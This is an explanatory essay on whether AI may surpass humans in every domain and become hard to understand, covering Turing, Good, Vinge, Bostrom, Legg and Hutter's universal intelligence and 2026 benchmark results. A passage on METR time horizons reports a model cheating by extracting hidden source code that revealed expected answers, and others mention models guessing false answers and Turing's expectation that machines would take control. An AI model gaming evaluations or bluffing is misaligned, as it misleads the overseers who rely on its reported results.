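# Why advanced AI might exceed human intelligence in every domain and become hard to understand

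## Two claims about advanced AI and where they came from

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to build machines that do tasks people need thought to do, such as proving a theorem, translating a letter or planning a journey. For almost as long as the field has existed, people in and around it have made two claims about where it might lead. The first is that machines may surpass people in every intellectual domain, becoming what writers now usually call superintelligences. The second is that people may be unable to predict what these machines do or understand how they do it.

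The second claim does not follow from the first, although the two often appear together as if it did. Two fairly ordinary computer programs show that it doesn't follow.

Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, played better than the people who wrote it. They could not have predicted its next move. *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in the online AI safety reference Arbital, points out that if they could have, they could have played at its level themselves by making the moves they predicted. But they had written the procedure it used to search possible continuations and score the resulting positions, and they knew that it would try to win and could output only chess moves. Even a very bad player can confidently predict that such a program will beat them.

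A small network with tens of thousands of adjustable numbers can learn from examples to read handwritten digits. A schoolchild can do the same, and the network can do nothing else. Yet if you printed out all its numbers, no line would explain how to tell a 4 from a 9. The network does tell them apart, so it must contain that information, but the information is spread across thousands of multiplications and extracting it takes research.

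"Hard to understand" can therefore mean three things. A system is unpredictable if nobody can predict its particular actions, even if they can predict the result. It is opaque if nobody has yet worked out how it operates internally. It is incomprehensible if no human could understand it even with a full and accurate explanation. Deep Blue's moves were unpredictable and the digit reader is opaque, but nobody has reason to think that either is incomprehensible.

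### Turing, Wiener and Good

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, made versions of both claims within about a year. In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", Turing (1950) suggested that engineers should write a simple "child machine" and educate it, partly with signals that stood for reward and punishment, instead of writing an adult mind by hand. He hoped that machines would eventually compete with people in all purely intellectual fields, but admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his views. He had tried the method on one machine and taught it a few things, but he thought his teaching was too unorthodox to count as a real success.

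The same pages contain an early statement of the idea that AI may be hard to understand. Turing wrote that the teacher of a learning machine will often be largely ignorant of what is going on inside it, though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. This ignorance comes from teaching a machine instead of programming each step, so it doesn't depend on the machine being clever.

Turing (1951) went further on the first claim in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for *The '51 Society*, a BBC radio discussion programme made in Manchester. He asked his audience to suppose that thinking machines were possible and considered what would follow. Machines would not die and could sharpen their wits on one another, so he expected them to outstrip human powers before long and at some stage to take control. The argument is thin because it rests mostly on the supposition that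 thinking machines are possible.

Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), arrived at the second claim without the first. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) allowed that people could perhaps understand any machine they built sooner or later. But he worried that, because machines work so much faster than people think, understanding might come only after the machine had finished its task and done its harm. This could happen even with machines that did not surpass human intelligence in any way. His evidence came from programs that adjusted their own play by studying past games. At checkers, after 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction, they could play markedly better than the person who had programmed them, using tactics that person had not foreseen. At chess they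 were still fair amateurs. Wiener thought that for a long time there would be some level at which the brain remained better.

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, wrote the version of the first claim that people still quote. In a 1965 paper, he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good inferred that such a machine would design better ones and set off an "intelligence explosion". In an extract on the website organism.earth, he predicted that someone would probably build the machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, but his definition and inference do not depend on the date.

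In his summary of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good predicts that the first such machine will probably use vast artificial neural circuitry, and that a theory of how groups of brain cells work together will partly explain its behaviour. Ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones, and Good asks, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" On this view, people would understand the machines less and less as the designs moved further from human ones.

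### Vinge and the failure of extrapolation

Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, made the second claim famous. He had published a story called "Bookworm, Run!" and wanted to follow it with one about the first human being with amplified intelligence. When he tried something like this, the editor John Campbell rejected it, saying "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge concluded that extrapolation breaks down at the point where greater-than-human minds appear. In *Omni* in January 1983, he compared that point to the centre of a black hole and called it a singularity. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* reprints the passage. He explained in 2001 that the creative impetus would no longer come from people, so the outcome would be in some sense unknowable.

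This explains well why novelists get stuck, but it is a weaker account of what anyone can know about a superhuman mind. A person who cannot write convincing dialogue for such a mind may still be able to establish some facts about it, as Deep Blue's programmers did about a much narrower machine.

The fullest version is in Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. Vinge quotes Good's definition and complains that Good did not pursue its most disturbing consequences. He expected greater-than-human intelligence to arrive between 2005 and 2030, largely because computer hardware was steadily improving. He acknowledged that such intelligence might never arrive. If single neurons do far more computing than most researchers believed, he wrote, the hardware of the day might fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion.

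He said he had only analogies for what would happen afterwards, chiefly the rise of humans among the animals. He also distinguished "weak" superhumanity, a human-equivalent mind running very fast, from "strong" superhumanity, a different kind of mind altogether. To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a sped-up dog would gain any human insight from a thousand years of thinking. An observer could make sense of a fast human-like mind given enough time, so the claim that people could never follow a machine's thinking depends on something like strong superhumanity.

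In an interview remark archived by Elon University, Vinge called things "completely unknowable beyond that point". The economist Robin Hanson pressed him on what he meant by "unknowable" in an online debate in September 1998. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not mean the word literally, and found little to object to in the milder phrase "qualitatively less understandable". Nine days later Vinge (1998), in *Singularity*, who was the person most responsible for joining the two claims, stated them separately as numbered points. The first was that superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and the second was that its existence would lead to forms of progress qualitatively less understandable than those of the past. In the same message he ranked the possible outcomes, and put second the possibility that no singularity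 would occur because people never learned to manage the complexity of software.

In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky more sharply distinguished Vinge's "event horizon" from Good's intelligence explosion. He treated them as logically distinct claims that support each other in their moderate forms but tend to conflict in their strong forms. Someone who believes the future is absolutely unpredictable once smarter-than-human minds exist cannot also predict that those minds will keep improving until they reach physical limits.

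### Bostrom's case for superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom worked mainly on the first claim and tried to quantify it. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), he defined superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and argued that it would probably arrive in the first third of the twenty-first century. He estimated that the brain performs roughly 10^17 operations a second, based on about 10^11 neurons, each with some 5,000 synapses that carry around 100 signals a second of perhaps 5 bits each. The roboticist Hans Moravec had reached a much lower figure, 10^14, by estimating the computing needed to match the retina and scaling up to the whole brain. The fastest supercomputer at the end of 1997 ran at 1.5 × 10^12 operations a second. If speeds kept doubling every 12 to 18 months, machines would reach the lower figure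 between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024.

Supercomputers passed both marks on about that schedule. Bostrom's argument about software was less accurate. He expected engineers to copy the brain's learning rules, of which he thought there might be only two or three. He doubted backpropagation, the standard method for training artificial networks, because it worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons and scaled badly beyond that. Today's systems use backpropagation in far larger networks. His mistake about the method is some reason to be cautious about any detailed account of how superintelligence will be reached.

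His later case relied less on trends. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom (2014) held that if scientific and technological progress continues, human-level machine intelligence (about as capable as a typical person across most intellectual tasks) is very likely, with superintelligence shortly after it, and that the timing is difficult to predict. That year he also published the book *Superintelligence*, which brought the subject to a wide public. Its first chapter, *Past developments and present capabilities*, puts little weight on the historical pattern of accelerating growth and distances itself from talk of "the singularity". Bostrom (2009) had already explained why superintelligence would matter in a short essay also titled *Superintelligence*, arguing that humans owe their dominance of the Earth to their brains and little of it to their muscles or teeth.

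### How a current AI system comes about

Current AI systems are more like Turing's child machine than like Deep Blue. Engineers write a network, which is a very long chain of simple arithmetic. Often hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, set how strongly each value in the chain affects the next. The parameters start out random, so the network at first produces gibberish.

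In the first stage of training, a program feeds the network passages of text, and the network gives a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. If it gave probability *p* to the word that did come next, the error is −log *p*, which is zero when *p* is 1, about 0.7 when *p* is 1/2, and about 4.6 when *p* is 1/100. Backpropagation works out, for each parameter, whether a slight increase would raise or lower this error. The program then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats the process over trillions of words. Predicting text well takes much more than grammar. The next word after "the capital of Peru is" depends on a fact, and the last line of a worked sum depends on arithmetic.

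After training on text, the model is trained by reward. It attempts tasks such as solving a mathematics problem with a known answer, writing code that must pass tests, or writing a reply that people will rate. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. Turing had noticed that rewards and punishments alone give a pupil very little information, and he wanted another way to convey it. In current systems, the earlier training on text provides much of this additional information.

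Many models now write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the answer. An AI agent is a model connected to software that lets it act over many steps, for example by running programs or searching the web and using the results.

The engineers choose the network's layout, the training text and the rewards, but they do not write the abilities. No one at an AI company wrote a procedure for translating Portuguese, and the company learns how well its model translates by testing it. As with the digit reader, but on a far larger scale, the staff can inspect every parameter and still be unable to explain how the model translates.

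### What each claim needs

For machines to surpass people in every domain, all of the following would have to be true:

- Human ability is not an upper limit on what a machine can do.
- Machines can overtake people everywhere, including at work where success is hard to measure, and do not stay far ahead at some tasks and behind at others.
- Progress continues past human level, through more computing power, human research or AI that does AI research, before rising difficulty or some shortage stops it.

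The second claim has several possible grounds, and any one of them would make machines hard to predict or understand in at least one sense:

- A more capable system picks actions that a less capable observer would not have found. This makes it unpredictable.
- Training leaves a system's workings in a form that people cannot read, and interpretability, the research that tries to read them, does not catch up. This makes it opaque, and it could hold for machines that never surpass anyone.
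- Some machine reasoning uses concepts that no human mind can form, so that even a complete and honest explanation would fail. This makes it incomprehensible.

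## What it means to exceed human intelligence in every domain

I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Later writers have changed whom the machine has to outperform, at which tasks, and by how much. A pocket calculator would qualify under a loose definition that only requires beating people at one task, such as arithmetic. It would be hard to confirm that any machine met the strictest definition.

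### Whom a superintelligence has to beat

Bostrom's best-known definition, from his 2014 book, describes a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest". "Virtually all" allows a few exceptions, and "of interest" excludes tasks that nobody cares about. But on the website Edge he wrote of outperforming the best human brains in "every significant cognitive domain", which allows no exceptions. *Superintelligence is coming soon*, a page on the AI Myths website that is critical of the idea, quotes another passage from the book, which requires outperforming the best current minds across "many very general cognitive domains". A machine that was far ahead in mathematics, law and medicine but very bad at managing people might meet this last definition but not the stricter ones.

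In 1998 Bostrom included scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among the fields in which a superintelligence would exceed humans. He left open whether it would run on a computer or on cultured brain tissue, and whether it would be conscious. But it had to be an intellect, and he excluded companies and the scientific community because they do much worse than a single human brain in many fields, such as real-time conversation.

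*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, sets a much higher bar. It uses AGI (artificial general intelligence) for a system that matches the median person on most cognitive tasks. A superintelligence has to outperform large groups of experts on virtually all tasks of human interest. The paper's example is a group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. Such a group is about the size of a whole specialised research field or a large corporation. A superintelligence would reliably do better than this group in a tenth of the time or less. A system that only matched human experts at everything would fall between AGI and superintelligence.

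Nobody can directly check whether an AI meets this bar, because that would require hiring tens of thousands of experts for every task. The closest thing to a test is a problem that a whole field has failed to solve after many years of work. AI systems have solved some problems like this in mathematics, but that is weak evidence about how they would do in law or diplomacy.

### Faster, more numerous or better

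Bostrom's book distinguishes three ways a machine could outdo people, which Katja Grace summarises in *Superintelligence 5*, her notes for a reading group on the book. A speed superintelligence does what a person can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and is best at jobs that divide into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all, much as people can do things that other animals cannot.

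Grace compares being ten times faster with having ten times as many people. Someone who thinks and types ten times faster will find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, but ten people searching at once will find it only a little sooner than one person would. Groups also lose time to communication, so she suggests that a fast mind can generally do whatever a comparable group can. A possible exception is a group whose members know different things.

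Bostrom thinks any of the three forms could eventually build the others, so in the long run they could all do the same tasks. In the short run, the form affects whether people can follow what the machine is doing, since the speed and quality forms correspond roughly to Vinge's "weak" and "strong" superhumanity.

### A measure that does not mention people

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many different environments. Legg and Hutter distilled this definition from those of psychologists and AI researchers. They wanted one that could rank a dog against a fly or measure how far a machine exceeds people, which a definition that only compares machines with people cannot do.

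They then turned this into a formula. An agent is anything that chooses actions. An environment is anything that answers each action with an observation and a reward, which is a number. The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can, and what earns reward differs from one environment to the next. The universal intelligence of an agent π (pi) is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E.

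- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate, including ones with random elements, as long as the total reward can never exceed 1.
- μ (mu) is one of these environments.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent would collect in μ on average, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A trillion zeros have low complexity, because a short loop prints them. A trillion coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the full list.
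- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight that the environment gets. Each extra bit of description halves it.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's score.

The weights are needed because E is infinite, so its members cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter favoured simple environments, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. They point out that intelligence tests already depend on this principle. Asked what follows 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 when k is 1, 2, 3 and 4, and its next value is 58. Examiners mark 58 wrong only because its rule is more complicated.

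A toy case with three environments shows how the sum works. In the first, the agent has two buttons and earns a reward whenever it switches from the one it pressed last time. The second is a playground slide, where resting at the bottom earns a little, climbing earns nothing, and sliding down earns about sixteen times as much as resting. The third is chess. Suppose their shortest descriptions are 3, 4 and 10 bits long (real ones would be much longer). The "learner" in the table notices simple patterns but tries to maximize only its next reward. The "planner" notices the same patterns and looks one step further ahead.

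| Environment | Weight | Chess program | Learner | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two buttons | 1/8 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Slide | 1/16 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Chess | 1/1024 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Score Υ | | 0.001 | 0.125 | 0.169 |

The chess program plays perfectly but gets less than 1% of the learner's score. Legg and Hutter judge Deep Blue the same way. They remark that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it.

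The planner gets the highest score even though it loses every game of chess. Υ is a weighted average, so an agent can score far above people without exceeding human intelligence in every domain.

The scores also depend on the programming language used to measure the descriptions, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. In a language with a one-bit command for chess, the weight on chess would be 1/2 and the chess program would easily score higher. Switching languages changes description lengths by at most a fixed amount, and Legg and Hutter expect the choice of language to matter little for very capable agents. They admit nobody has found an elegant way to pick the language.

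### AIXI, the agent with the highest possible score

Hutter described AIXI, the agent that maximises Υ, before the measure existed. AIXI treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about which one it is in, with the weights above as starting probabilities. After each observation, it raises the probability of the hypotheses that predicted the observation well and lowers the rest. It then calculates the expected reward of every possible course of action across all the hypotheses and takes the first step of the best one. It explores without being specifically instructed to, because learning which environment it is in often leads to more reward later.

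No computer can run AIXI. To find K(μ), it would have to know which short programs produce a description of μ, but some programs run forever without producing anything, and no general method can identify all of them in advance. Even if K were known, working through every possible future would be infeasible. Υ also depends on K, so nobody can calculate it exactly. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call it "only asymptotically computable", meaning a program can get ever closer to the true value without reaching it.

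AIXI has the highest average performance across environments, but another agent can still do better in a particular one. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks about each one, "Yes or No?" The player gets the note for answering "Yes" and loses it for answering "No", so after a dozen rounds any intelligent player will keep saying "Yes". In the thirteenth round, the man shoots anyone who says "Yes". A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say "No" and survive.

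AIXI is useful mainly as the top end of a scale. Genewein and colleagues place AGI and superintelligence below it, and say that superintelligences could only approximate it. AIXI isn't evidence that anyone can build a machine far above human level. It's also unclear where people would fall on the scale. Legg and Hutter suspect that people might not score very highly compared with some learning programs, because much of the brain is set up to process information from human senses.

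### Hard cases

AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players at Go, is better than people only at that game. Because its advantage is so narrow, Genewein and colleagues explicitly exclude it from superintelligence, and it doesn't meet Bostrom's definitions either. Neither does a pocket calculator, for the same reason. AI Myths argues that if superintelligence meant anything that exceeds human intelligence, the loosest definition, a calculator would qualify, and a dog would be superintelligent at catching drug smugglers. The dog is a slightly different case because much of its advantage comes from its sense of smell. A fair comparison of intelligence would give both sides the same information and see which used it better.

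A harder case is a box that contains a calculator, a Go program and thousands of other specialised programs. These definitions are based on performance, so the box would qualify if it beat people at virtually everything. Legg and Hutter accept this even for a gigantic table of prepared answers. In practice, though, people constantly face new tasks, and a box that could not learn would fail at them, as Deep Blue would fail at altered chess.

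A large number of workers is not enough by itself to make a superintelligence. A million copies of an average office worker could check more invoices than any firm on Earth, but if no copy could follow a difficult proof, a million of them might get no further than one. They would also lack the varied knowledge that makes real groups useful, unless they trained for different jobs. To qualify as Bostrom's collective superintelligence, they would together have to far outperform any existing system across many general domains. Genewein and colleagues allow a superintelligence to consist of millions of instances, but it would still have to outperform tens of thousands of experts.

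If the people being compared with a machine can use AI, the standard for superintelligence rises as their tools improve. In the extreme case, they could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and handing it the task. Genewein and colleagues avoid this by limiting people to 2010 technology, since ten years with those tools would not be enough to build a superintelligence. The drawback is that a machine could count as superintelligent even if people using newer AI could match it at many tasks.

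They also considered defining superintelligence as the point at which adding a large group of people to the machine no longer improves its results. This definition would be stricter, perhaps much stricter, because people with good tools might keep contributing for a long time. They decided against it partly because readers might conclude that people had become unnecessary, when people would still be needed to get results that people found worthwhile.

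Taste and moral judgement have no agreed score. Legg and Hutter's formula does not provide one, because somebody must first decide what earns reward. If moral judgements were scored by how well a panel of people liked them, a machine might predict the panel's verdicts better than any person could, but that would not convince anyone who thought the panel had poor judgement that the machine's was better than a human's. Some parts of moral judgement are easier to score, such as foreseeing the consequences of an action or noticing contradictions in an argument. For the rest, "exceeds humans" has no settled meaning. A defender of Bostrom's 2014 definition can treat these domains as exceptions, but then the claim no longer covers every domain.

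### Is "more intelligent than humans" well defined?

Some critics think the problem goes well beyond taste and morals. The technology writer Kevin Kelly argues in his essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. He thinks intelligence is a mixture of many abilities, though people imagine it as a single quantity, like loudness. Nobody has managed to rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. A squirrel, he says, can remember the exact location of several thousand acorns for years, which no person can do.

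*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, replies that one agent can still exceed another even if intelligence consists of many separate abilities. Playing center field in baseball takes several skills, including running, throwing and hitting, and every major league center fielder is far better than the post's author at all of them. If ability is a list of numbers, one agent exceeds another when all its numbers are higher. Many pairs, including people and squirrels, can't be ranked this way, but some can, so it is meaningful to talk about exceeding human intelligence in every domain.

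A commenter on the post objected that nobody has a list of the skills intelligence requires, the way everyone knows what skills a center fielder needs. I think this matters less than it seems.

The definitions above compare performance on tasks, such as proving a theorem or negotiating a contract. People can judge who did a task better without knowing which mental skills it requires.

Kelly's better argument is about trade-offs. Engineers cannot optimise everything at once, so he expects a general-purpose mind to do many things passably but none as well as a specialised one. He notes that after two hundred years of industry, no single machine can beat an average person at every physical task, and he predicts that the same will be true of AI.

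A superintelligence only has to outperform people. A general machine could lose to a dedicated program at every task and still do better than any human, and it could also run the dedicated programs itself. The blog post *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* adds that the trade-offs that constrain evolved brains need not constrain artificial ones. For example, the size of the skull limits a brain but not a data centre.

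These replies do not show that a single machine will exceed humans in every domain. Some human abilities may depend on human limits. Genewein and colleagues discuss the machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence's suggestion that people form deep models of the world and of one another because they can communicate only slowly. Machines that exchange data quickly might never need such models. Training on human writing seems to give machines some of these models anyway, but Genewein and colleagues think it is unclear whether that is enough.

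Another objection is that human intelligence is not general. AI Myths quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who says that human intelligence is "specialized in the problem of being human", just as an octopus's is specialised in being an octopus. A human brain in an octopus's body would probably fail. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has also argued that human intelligence is highly specialised.

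Human intelligence is specialised, which is a good reason not to treat "human-level" and "general" as synonyms. This doesn't show that machines cannot overtake people, since a specialised mind leaves plenty of room for improvement outside its speciality. But it suggests that the hardest tasks for machines to beat people at may be those that evolution fitted people to do.

Chollet also argues that a superhuman brain in a human body would probably achieve no more than a smart person does today, because people with exceptionally high IQs do not achieve proportionally exceptional things. If he is right, superintelligence may be harder to reach than its proponents expect, but the concept would still make sense. The definitions are about performance, so a machine whose circumstances limited it to ordinary achievements would not meet them.

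The no-free-lunch theorems look like a more serious objection because they are mathematically proven. Suppose an unknown rule labels each of three objects 0 or 1, so there are eight possible rules. After a learner sees the first two labels, two rules still fit, and they disagree about the third object. If all eight rules were equally likely at the start, every learner would guess the third label correctly half the time on average. Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter prove a general version in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011). With n possible labels and all rules equally likely, every algorithm has an average error of (n − 1)/n on new cases, which is 1/2 for two labels and 9/10 for ten. Some critics have concluded from these theorems that universal intelligence is impossible.

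The proof assumes that every possible rule is equally likely. Almost every rule on a complete list looks like a series of coin tosses. There are so few short programs that fewer than one rule in a million has a description more than 20 bits shorter than its full list of labels. If real-world problems were drawn evenly from such a list, experience would not help anyone predict better than chance. People do learn from experience, so the problems they face must be much more orderly than most rules on the list. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity...* (2023) argues that real-world problems share a great deal of structure, and that neural networks are well suited to it.

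Legg and Hutter similarly reply that the standard no-free-lunch theorems do not apply to their formula, because it does not weight all environments equally. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes their attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects their use of Occam's razor to choose the weights. This disagreement affects what score an agent should get, but it does not support the no-free-lunch objection, because a learner can do better than chance on any set of problems that favours some patterns over others, provided the learner favours them too.

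## Where AI already outperforms people and where it does not

By late 2026, AI systems had surpassed specialists on many exams and at a few practical skills, but freelancers still did better on most projects in a broad test of paid computer work. Each result depends heavily on which people the testers chose for comparison and which kinds of work they left out.

### Examinations and persuasion

FrontierMath is a set of hundreds of unpublished problems that mathematicians wrote to test AI, each with an answer that a program can check. When Glazer and colleagues introduced it in 2024, leading models solved fewer than 2% of the problems. Benjamin Todd writes in "AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it" (October 2026) that models had reached 94% by September 2026.

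The human baseline is rough. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI, which runs the test, gave teams of strong mathematics students and specialists four and a half hours to work on a sample of the problems. The average team solved about 19%, and all the teams combined solved about 35%. Specialists who had several days and could choose their problems would presumably do much better. So a score of 94% is far above what people manage in an afternoon, but it doesn't show that models beat every expert in that expert's own field. The proofs of famous open problems that AI systems found in 2026 are better evidence for that claim.

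The human baseline is firmer in biology and chemistry. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, on topics such as experiment design and laboratory technique, and gave them to people with PhDs or similar experience. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, these experts scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. In biology, the best models of 2022 scored about 40% lower than the experts, and the best models of 2025 scored about 60% higher, which works out to a score of roughly 61%. Models also gave better advice than experts on experiments that had gone wrong. But they struggled to design a plasmid (a ring of DNA used in genetic engineering) from start to finish. They could find the pieces in online databases but still fail to put them together in the right order.

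Hackenburg et al. (June 2026), in "AI systems out-persuade expert humans", found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This bears on whether AI could exceed humans in every domain, because Bostrom's 1998 list of what a superintelligence must excel at included social skills. Persuasion is only part of social skill, since someone can be very good at winning donations and very bad at holding a team together.

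### Whole jobs

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an AI agent can complete a freelance project from the client's brief to the finished files. It uses 240 projects that professionals had already completed, in fields including animation, architecture, audio production and data analysis. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200. The agent receives the same brief and files as the freelancer. Three evaluators compare the results and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects where the vote is yes.

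In October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. About 18% of the agents' deliverables had corrupt or empty files, and 36% were incomplete, including 8-second videos when the brief called for 8 minutes. The successes were mostly sound effects, logos, written reports and interactive charts. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2" that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

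The 41.3% score does not mean the model is 41% as good as a person, because each project compares it with the specialist who did that job. Hardly any freelancer can animate a character, mix a soundtrack and draw a floor plan to a professional standard, so one person attempting the whole index alone might well score below the model. But a client with one job to fill can hire the specialist, who still does better on most of these projects. The same model can therefore look superhuman or subhuman depending on whether it is compared with one person or with a labour market, and the stricter definitions of superintelligence use something closer to the market.

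### How long a task agents can finish

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do on their own, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human expert. For each agent, METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The experts who set the times have about five years' experience on average but are new to the project, so METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares them to new hires or outside contractors. Agents usually finish several times faster than people, so the horizon isn't the time an agent spends working.

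Cotra (2026) recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the horizon doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. It reached about five hours with Claude Opus 4.5 at the end of 2025 and about 12 hours with Opus 4.6 within three months. By then the measurements had become very noisy, and the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

Time horizon estimates can also depend on how evaluators count cheating. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and found that it cheated on some tasks. On one, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The model's horizon is about 11.3 hours if METR counts such attempts as failures, which is its normal practice, and more than 270 hours if it counts them as successes.

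Part of the trouble is a shortage of long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the suite that METR (2026) introduced in January take a person eight hours or more, and METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

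The trend has held up better than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated it to account for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, whereas a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Some doublings are also harder to achieve than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take people two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

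The horizon may not describe ordinary work. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic checks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with OpenAI's and Google's internal figures for research tasks their staff give to AI. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of the gap may come from the extrapolation, since Naam wasn't comparing direct measurements on the same tasks, but the gap is consistent with METR's own results on messy work.

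### Guessing, judgement and physical work

Models also differ greatly in how often they make up an answer. The firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions and reports a "hallucination rate", which is how often a model guessed instead of admitting that it did not know, among the questions it failed to answer correctly. The rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, according to "OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index..." (Artificial Analysis, November 2026). In late October it was 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, according to "Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1..." (Artificial Analysis, October 2026).

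Suppose two models each answer 70 questions out of 100 correctly. The one with a rate of 59% would give about 18 false answers and decline the other 12 questions, while the one with a rate of 4% would give about one false answer and decline 29. A user would find the second far easier to rely on, although both score the same on knowledge. These figures compare models with one another, not with people, who also bluff. The wide spread suggests that guessing depends partly on how a company trains its model and is not a fixed limit of the technology.

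AI may have more trouble with work that can't be judged clearly or quickly. Training by reward requires a way to score results, and while a program can check a piece of code in seconds, it may take years to learn whether a research direction was a good choice. METR's November update included some tasks of this sort. Models designed new tests of AI for METR's staff to score, and Newsroom America reports that the staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are only two tasks, and METR's staff were judging work in their own speciality, but both results fit the explanation.

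The available evidence covers little physical work. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that needed it, such as local photography, and Genewein and colleagues don't discuss progress in robotics. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that high-level reasoning is easy for machines and basic perception is hard, roughly the reverse of how the two feel to people. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) reports a somewhat similar pattern in its estimates of eight abilities for each of several AI systems. Language, factual memory and social cognition were among the strongest abilities, while planning actions, working out how to use things to reach a goal, and object permanence (knowing that a thing still exists when it is out of sight) were among the weakest. All the systems had similar profiles, so switching to a different model would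 not have filled the gaps.

If the definition of superintelligence covers only intellectual work, an AI system could meet it even if it controlled a robot clumsily. It would still have to be able to plan how to get a piano down a staircase, because planning is intellectual work.

### What a score leaves out

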